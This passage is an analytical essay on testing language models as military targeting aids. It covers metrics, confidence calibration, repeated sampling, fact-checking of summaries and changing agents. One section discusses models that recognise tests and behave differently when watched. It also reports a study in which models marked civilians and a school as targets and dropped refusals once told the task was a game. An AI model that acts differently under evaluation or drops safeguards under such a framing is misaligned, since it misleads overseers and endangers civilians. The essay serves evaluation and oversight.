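The companies that make the models mostly test for other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. Armies may have unpublished test results, but outsiders can only ask what a test could measure and look at experiments on similar tasks.

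### Closed questions

If the army asks a model only whether the vehicle in a picture is military, the model is a classifier, and testers can score it like any other. Language models sometimes decline to answer, so testers also have to decide how to score refusals. A refusal does not identify a target to the attacker, so it should count as a miss when the vehicle is a target, but never as evidence that a vehicle is civilian.

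A yes-or-no answer gives only one operating point. An engineer can shift it by rewording the question, for example from "might be military" to "is certainly military". But rewording can also change which vehicles the model rates as more likely to be military, so the results from several wordings may not lie on a single curve.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test of how well models identify people of interest from social media posts. The company generated 200 sets of posts from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to link accounts that belonged to the same person and sort people into targets of interest, their associates, and others. Claude Mythos Preview did best on both tasks. It took about 11 minutes on a typical set, which an analyst would need two and a half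 hours just to read. Anthropic calls the results only suggestive because the invented posts are not fully realistic. The categories are also those of an intelligence service, for which a "target of interest" may simply be someone who has useful information and cannot lawfully be attacked.

Anthropic reports a measure called F1, which combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

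Like precision, F1 changes with the base rate. At a threshold of 1.72, the aid in the invented town has an F1 of about 55%. Around the barracks, where three people in ten are fighters, the same aid at the same threshold has an F1 of 90%.

F1 is also a poor measure for developers to optimise. The threshold that gives the highest F1 always falls where a person's probability of being a real target is half that F1, so that probability can never exceed 50%. In the town, the highest possible F1 is about 73%, at a score threshold of about 2.48, and people just above that threshold have only a 37% chance of being fighters. An army that tuned its aid for the best F1 would therefore flag some people who are more likely to be civilians than fighters, and striking them on the flag alone would fall below the minimum that Haque and Ferzan each defend.

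When a question has one right answer but no categories, testers can measure how far off the model is. Anthropic asked models where 6,000 photographs had been taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and it placed 24% of the photographs within one kilometre. That is better than the best players of a similar online guessing game. It is accurate enough to help decide where to look for someone, but far too coarse for finding a house.

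### Where a score might come from

To set a threshold, testers need a confidence score for each answer. They can get it from the model's token probabilities, from the agreement among repeated answers, or by prompting the model for a confidence estimate.

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the answer has to be "yes" or "no", testers can use the probability of "yes" as a score and draw an ordinary ROC curve from it. But commercial providers often do not reveal these probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research on models trained with human feedback in which the confidence the models expressed in words was more reliable than the underlying probabilities.

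Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes "yes", so the probability of that token may be close to 100% even if the reasoning contains a mistake. The confidence a model states has a similar weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the model produces this figure last, given the question, the reasoning and the answer it has already written.

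Recent measurements of models' stated confidence vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). The worst scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than guessing at 25% would have.

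The paper's conclusion that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated is weaker than it sounds, because the two models in question both scored 0.103. The differences further down the list are large enough to matter, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy could choose a model whose 90% confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested harder questions. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed entries that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability of success was 62%, but it resolved nine of the 87 (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50%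 every time.

Its scores still carried some information. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. The area under the ROC curve was 0.71. If the scores for resolved and unresolved conjectures follow bell curves of equal spread, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, compared with 3 for the town's aid. With only nine successes, the true d′ could be much higher or lower.

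Predicting whether one can prove a theorem differs from judging a photograph, and the model chose its own conjectures, so the sample probably favoured those it was overconfident about. But an army that used stated confidence for targeting would probably see a similar pattern. Scores like these can help an officer decide which files to read first, but it would be dangerous to compare them directly with a certainty threshold. An officer who wanted to be more than half sure would have accepted nearly all of these predictions, and nine in ten of them were wrong.

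Recalibration could fix this in principle, because the ranking of the scores was more accurate than their values, but the army would have to recalibrate whenever the model or the wording of the question changed.

### Asking the same question sixteen times

The remaining way to get a score is to run the model repeatedly. If it outputs "military" in 19 runs out of 20, the army could treat that as a score of 95%. The validity of that score depends on whether the model's mistakes vary from run to run.

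In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

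The gap arises partly because small error rates compound. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, its chance of giving sixteen correct answers in a row is about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is 86% because mistakes cluster, with models getting some questions wrong repeatedly and others right every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs.

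Repeated answers are therefore a limited source of confidence, because they reveal only the mistakes that vary between runs. If a model mistakes the same farm truck for a launcher every time, 20 runs will agree and the score will be 100%. With 20 runs, the score can also move only in steps of five percentage points. To find 90% of the fighters in the town with 90% precision, an aid can wrongly flag at most 0.31% of civilians. Even a rule requiring all 20 answers to identify someone as a fighter might wrongly flag a larger share, and the army would have no stricter setting available.

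Asking a second model does not fully solve the problem, because different models often fail on the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

The questions were not drawn from military tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they tried during the writing got it wrong, so the rate for easy questions in general is probably higher than 97%. About 73% of wrong answers were errors in seeing, mostly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Reading drone footage requires getting these right. Longer reasoning helped much less on questions about images than on mathematical ones. With Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the consistent score from 67% to 70% on questions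 about images and from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions.

Engineers trained a language-and-vision model on the MSTAR radar images, and it identified fine details of vehicles with 98% accuracy, according to ScienceToStartup's summary of the study. This suggests that training on one narrow task may remove many of these errors. But conventional networks already classify the same images almost perfectly, and the images lack civilian vehicles.

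### Summaries and nominations

Many of the tasks that make language models attractive to a headquarters are open-ended, such as summarising a file or listing the twenty most important targets in a district. In these tasks the model can invent facts or omit them, but testers cannot calculate a false-positive rate because they cannot count the false statements the model could have made but did not.

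Testers can check a model's report against the file it was based on and count the errors and omissions. Imagine that the army in the invented town has a 300-page file on a warehouse in the harbour district. Two analysts have read all of it and listed 40 facts that bear on whether the warehouse is a military objective. A language model then writes a report, and the analysts trace each of its 50 claims back to the file. They find that 46 match, three distort a detail such as a date, and one, that rockets arrived on 3 May, has no basis in the file. The report covers 34 of the 40 facts, and one of the six it omits is that a relief organisation rented the ground floor in April.

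| Measure | Result for this report | Nearest equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 46 of 50, or 92% | Precision |
| Omissions against the known file | 6 of 40, or 15% | One minus the detection rate |
| Invented claims per report | 1 | False alarms per square kilometre |

These figures do not measure how serious each mistake is, and the worst are those involving the rockets and the relief organisation. If the model had left out the four faulty claims, every claim in the report would have been supported, but an officer would still not have learned that aid workers were in the building. A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing less, just as a detector can raise its precision by flagging less. Testers should therefore report omissions alongside the share of supported claims, and separately count the claims and omissions that would change the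 legal assessment.

They also need a rule for what counts as one claim. "Three lorries unloaded crates at night" could be one claim or four, and splitting sentences more finely can raise or lower the share even though the report is the same. Video detection has the same problem, since a rock wrongly flagged in thirty frames could count as one false alarm or thirty.

Testers can learn little from one report, so they have to repeat the exercise. If 10 out of 200 reports contained an invented or missing fact that mattered to the legal assessment, the rate would be 5%, with 95% limits of about 2.4% and 9%. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 17 of 340 reports a day would contain such an error, and possibly as many as 30. Even if 300 reports contained no such error, testers could conclude only that the rate is below 1% (by the 3 ÷ n rule), which could still mean three a day.

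Reviewers can catch some of these errors more easily than they can catch the wrong flags of an aid that scores people. A taxi driver whose records resemble a fighter's still looks suspicious when a reviewer reads the records, but a reviewer who opens the file will find nothing there to support the claim about rockets. This check takes seconds if the model has to give a page number for every claim. However, page numbers don't help reviewers find facts that the report left out. To catch omissions, they have to read the file, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

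Some qualities of a report can't be counted, such as whether it draws a sensible conclusion from conflicting evidence, but experts can grade them. The US Army War College examines its students orally, and the faculty grade them on how well they integrate the course's concepts, on strategic thinking and on communication. A student must get at least a B in each. That rule is worth copying because language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and an average would let fluent prose make up for weak reasoning. Graders also disagree, so an army should have at least two of them grade each report without seeing each other's marks, and publish how often they agreed.

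Lists of proposed targets are easier to test. As with Lavender's list, checking a random sample would give the precision but not the detection rate. An army can get around this by asking the model the same closed question about each building in a district of 20,000, instead of asking for the district's twenty most important targets. That takes far more computing, but every building gets an answer, so testers can count the ones the model passed over as well as the ones it flagged.

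### Agents whose parts change

An agent is a language model that works through several steps on its own, such as searching databases, running other software and deciding what to look at next. Its results depend on its instructions, its tools, the data it can reach and the version of the model. If an army has three sets of instructions, two sets of tools and four models to choose from, it has 24 different agents. Ruling out an error rate above 1% for each agent would take 300 independent, error-free trials, or 7,200 in all.

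Small changes to a model or its settings can have large effects on its consistency. When Kelly and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon less time to reason, as a hurried user might well do, the share of families it answered consistently fell from 81% to 63%. The same measure rose from 50% to 74% between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, 5.2. Despite the improvement, an army that had set a threshold on the older version's scores would have to set it again. Users do not always control when a model changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a newer model.

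Maven has faced a larger change of this kind. Claude supplied the platform's language functions until early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but that it is unclear which, if any, will run in Maven. Any error rate the military may have measured with Claude would not carry over to a successor. The no-code tool adds to the problem because every function a user builds is in effect a new, untested aid.

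An army can keep a set of test cases with known answers that the developers cannot see. After each change to a model, it can run the old and new versions on all of these cases instead of starting its evaluation from nothing. If the versions disagree on 30 cases out of 1,000, staff need to examine only those 30 to see which version is better on that set. This works when the model answers closed questions or chooses from a fixed list of actions.

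*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play states in 90 simulated crises. Because the models chose from a fixed catalogue of categorised actions, Drinkall could count their strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also gave each strike a simulated number of civilian casualties, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testers who asked for one decision at a time would have missed this rise. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

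### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a classifier that recognises tanks, a language model can react to being in a test, because signs of a test are part of its input. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably an evaluation. If they then behave differently, the error rate from the test will differ from the error rate in use, however many cases the testers run.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured error rate could be much too low. Suppose that a model wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, or 0.5%, and that it recognised the test in 800 of those cases. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of those 800 vehicles but 1.7% of the other 200. In the field, where nothing looks like a test, its false-positive rate would be 1.7%, more than three times the measured rate. Among 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly flag 170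 instead of 50. A larger test of the same kind would not correct the underestimate, because it would only measure the 0.5% more precisely.

There is good evidence that a model's conduct in targeting tasks depends on the kind of situation described in its input. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers three exercises. In the first, models marked targets in computer-generated pictures of a battlefield. In the second, they surveyed a battlefield by drone and saw the casualties that followed their reports. The third used real satellite images of Minab, where an American missile destroyed a school beside a naval compound. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the tests covered 14 models from eight developers.

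Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and many marked the school. They refused only occasionally, and those that did usually went ahead once the testers told them the task was a game. So the refusal rate depended on a sentence in the instructions that was unrelated to the picture.

This is a serious warning about misuse, but it is not an error rate. Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real military workflows. A model that marks a school after being asked to find and rank targets near a military complex may be following the request too readily, or may have mistaken the school for part of the complex. Both failures would be dangerous, but better instructions might reduce the first, while the second needs better data or image recognition.

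The game experiment also does not show which way a test misleads. A model may be more careful than it would be in use if it recognises a test of its safety, or less careful if it takes computer-generated pictures for a game. An army can find out by placing old files with known answers among the live ones, with the same safeguard as in the test of human reviewers, and comparing the results with those from a declared test on the same kind of files. If the model does much worse on the planted files, the declared test does not reliably predict its performance in use.

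A model may also have seen the test data during training. Anthropic checked for this in a task where models had to work out where people lived from old public Twitter posts. It gave the models 185 pseudonyms from the collection without any posts. No model did better than always guessing New York City, so the models were probably not recalling the answers. Tests of targeting aids on published images should include a similar check, which takes little effort.

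### Refusing the technology or narrowing the task

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative models are unfit for targeting. They fabricate outputs, which she considers inherent to probabilistic systems, and they are unlikely to cope with situations outside their training data, which are common in war. She also considers the distinction between targeting aids and autonomous weapons superficial, because people who use the aids tend to defer to them.

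Khlaaf's last argument relies on a concession by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* reports that on 26 February 2026 he said frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Iran campaign, in which Claude reportedly helped to identify targets, began two days later. Khlaaf argues that a model too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons must also be too unreliable to use as a targeting aid.

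That follows if reviewers approve the model's proposals with little scrutiny, as the evidence on 20-second checks and automation bias suggests some do, but not if they check each proposal against independent evidence and reject most of the wrong ones. The strength of her argument therefore depends on the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, which an army can measure.

Her factual claims are less secure. She says generative models are often 50% accurate but doesn't name a task, so her figure has the same defect as an advertised 90%. Her claim about unfamiliar problems is also too strong, since ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved nine previously unsolved conjectures. But it failed on 78 others while predicting that it would probably succeed, which supports her worry about confident errors better than any average does.

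Human Rights Watch, whose proposed moratorium includes generative AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the law, which requires attackers to be able to anticipate the effects of the methods they use. On this view, an army that fields a system it cannot predict has breached its obligations even if no civilians are harmed. The argument is strongest against agents whose components change and against open-ended nominations. It is weaker against closed questions, where an army can predict the error rate about as well as for any other classifier, though not the individual errors.

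People who think the problem is manageable would narrow the task. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares weapons with Waymo's self-driving taxis, which work because the company collected data over millions of miles and tested rigorously. Even so, the taxis drive only in limited, carefully mapped places. General-purpose models have had no such preparation for war. An army could follow Waymo's method by restricting a model to one question about one kind of image in one region, and keeping its instructions and version fixed.

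Narrowing the task gives up much of what makes a language model attractive. If the army only wants to know whether a vehicle is military, a purpose-built detector may do the job as well, and engineers know far more about how to test one. The case for a language model is stronger for closed questions about text, which older software handled badly. A model could check each file on the town's target list for any sign that civilians use the building, answering "yes" or "no". An analyst could dismiss a wrong "yes" in a few minutes, and a wrong "no" would leave the staff no worse off than without the model, as long as they kept looking for themselves. For the warehouse, that question would have been more useful than the summary.

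Shoker and Dorsey instead propose evaluating the model together with the data, the interface, the people, the chain of command and the pace of work. This helps with open-ended uses. A model that writes summaries has no false-positive rate, but testers can measure one for the staff who read the summaries, because the staff either approve or reject each target and those decisions can be counted.

A test might give a staff 400 old files at the speed of a real campaign, half of them on lawful targets and half on protected people and buildings. If the staff approve 150 of the lawful targets and 6 of the protected ones, the workflow has a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6% for the false-positive rate. The share of approvals that are correct in the field also depends on the base rate of lawful targets. At these error rates, 96%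 of approvals will be correct if half of the files that reach the staff concern lawful targets, but only 74% will be correct if one file in ten does.

Such a test does not explain why the staff made a mistake, and it gives only a single operating point. Its result holds only for the model version, instructions, staffing and pace that the testers used. An army that gave its staff two hours per file in the test and ten minutes in the war would have no measured error rate for the war. But the same is true of a staff that works without software, and an army could use files it already holds to meet Shoker and Dorsey's demand that states prove such systems reliable before using them.
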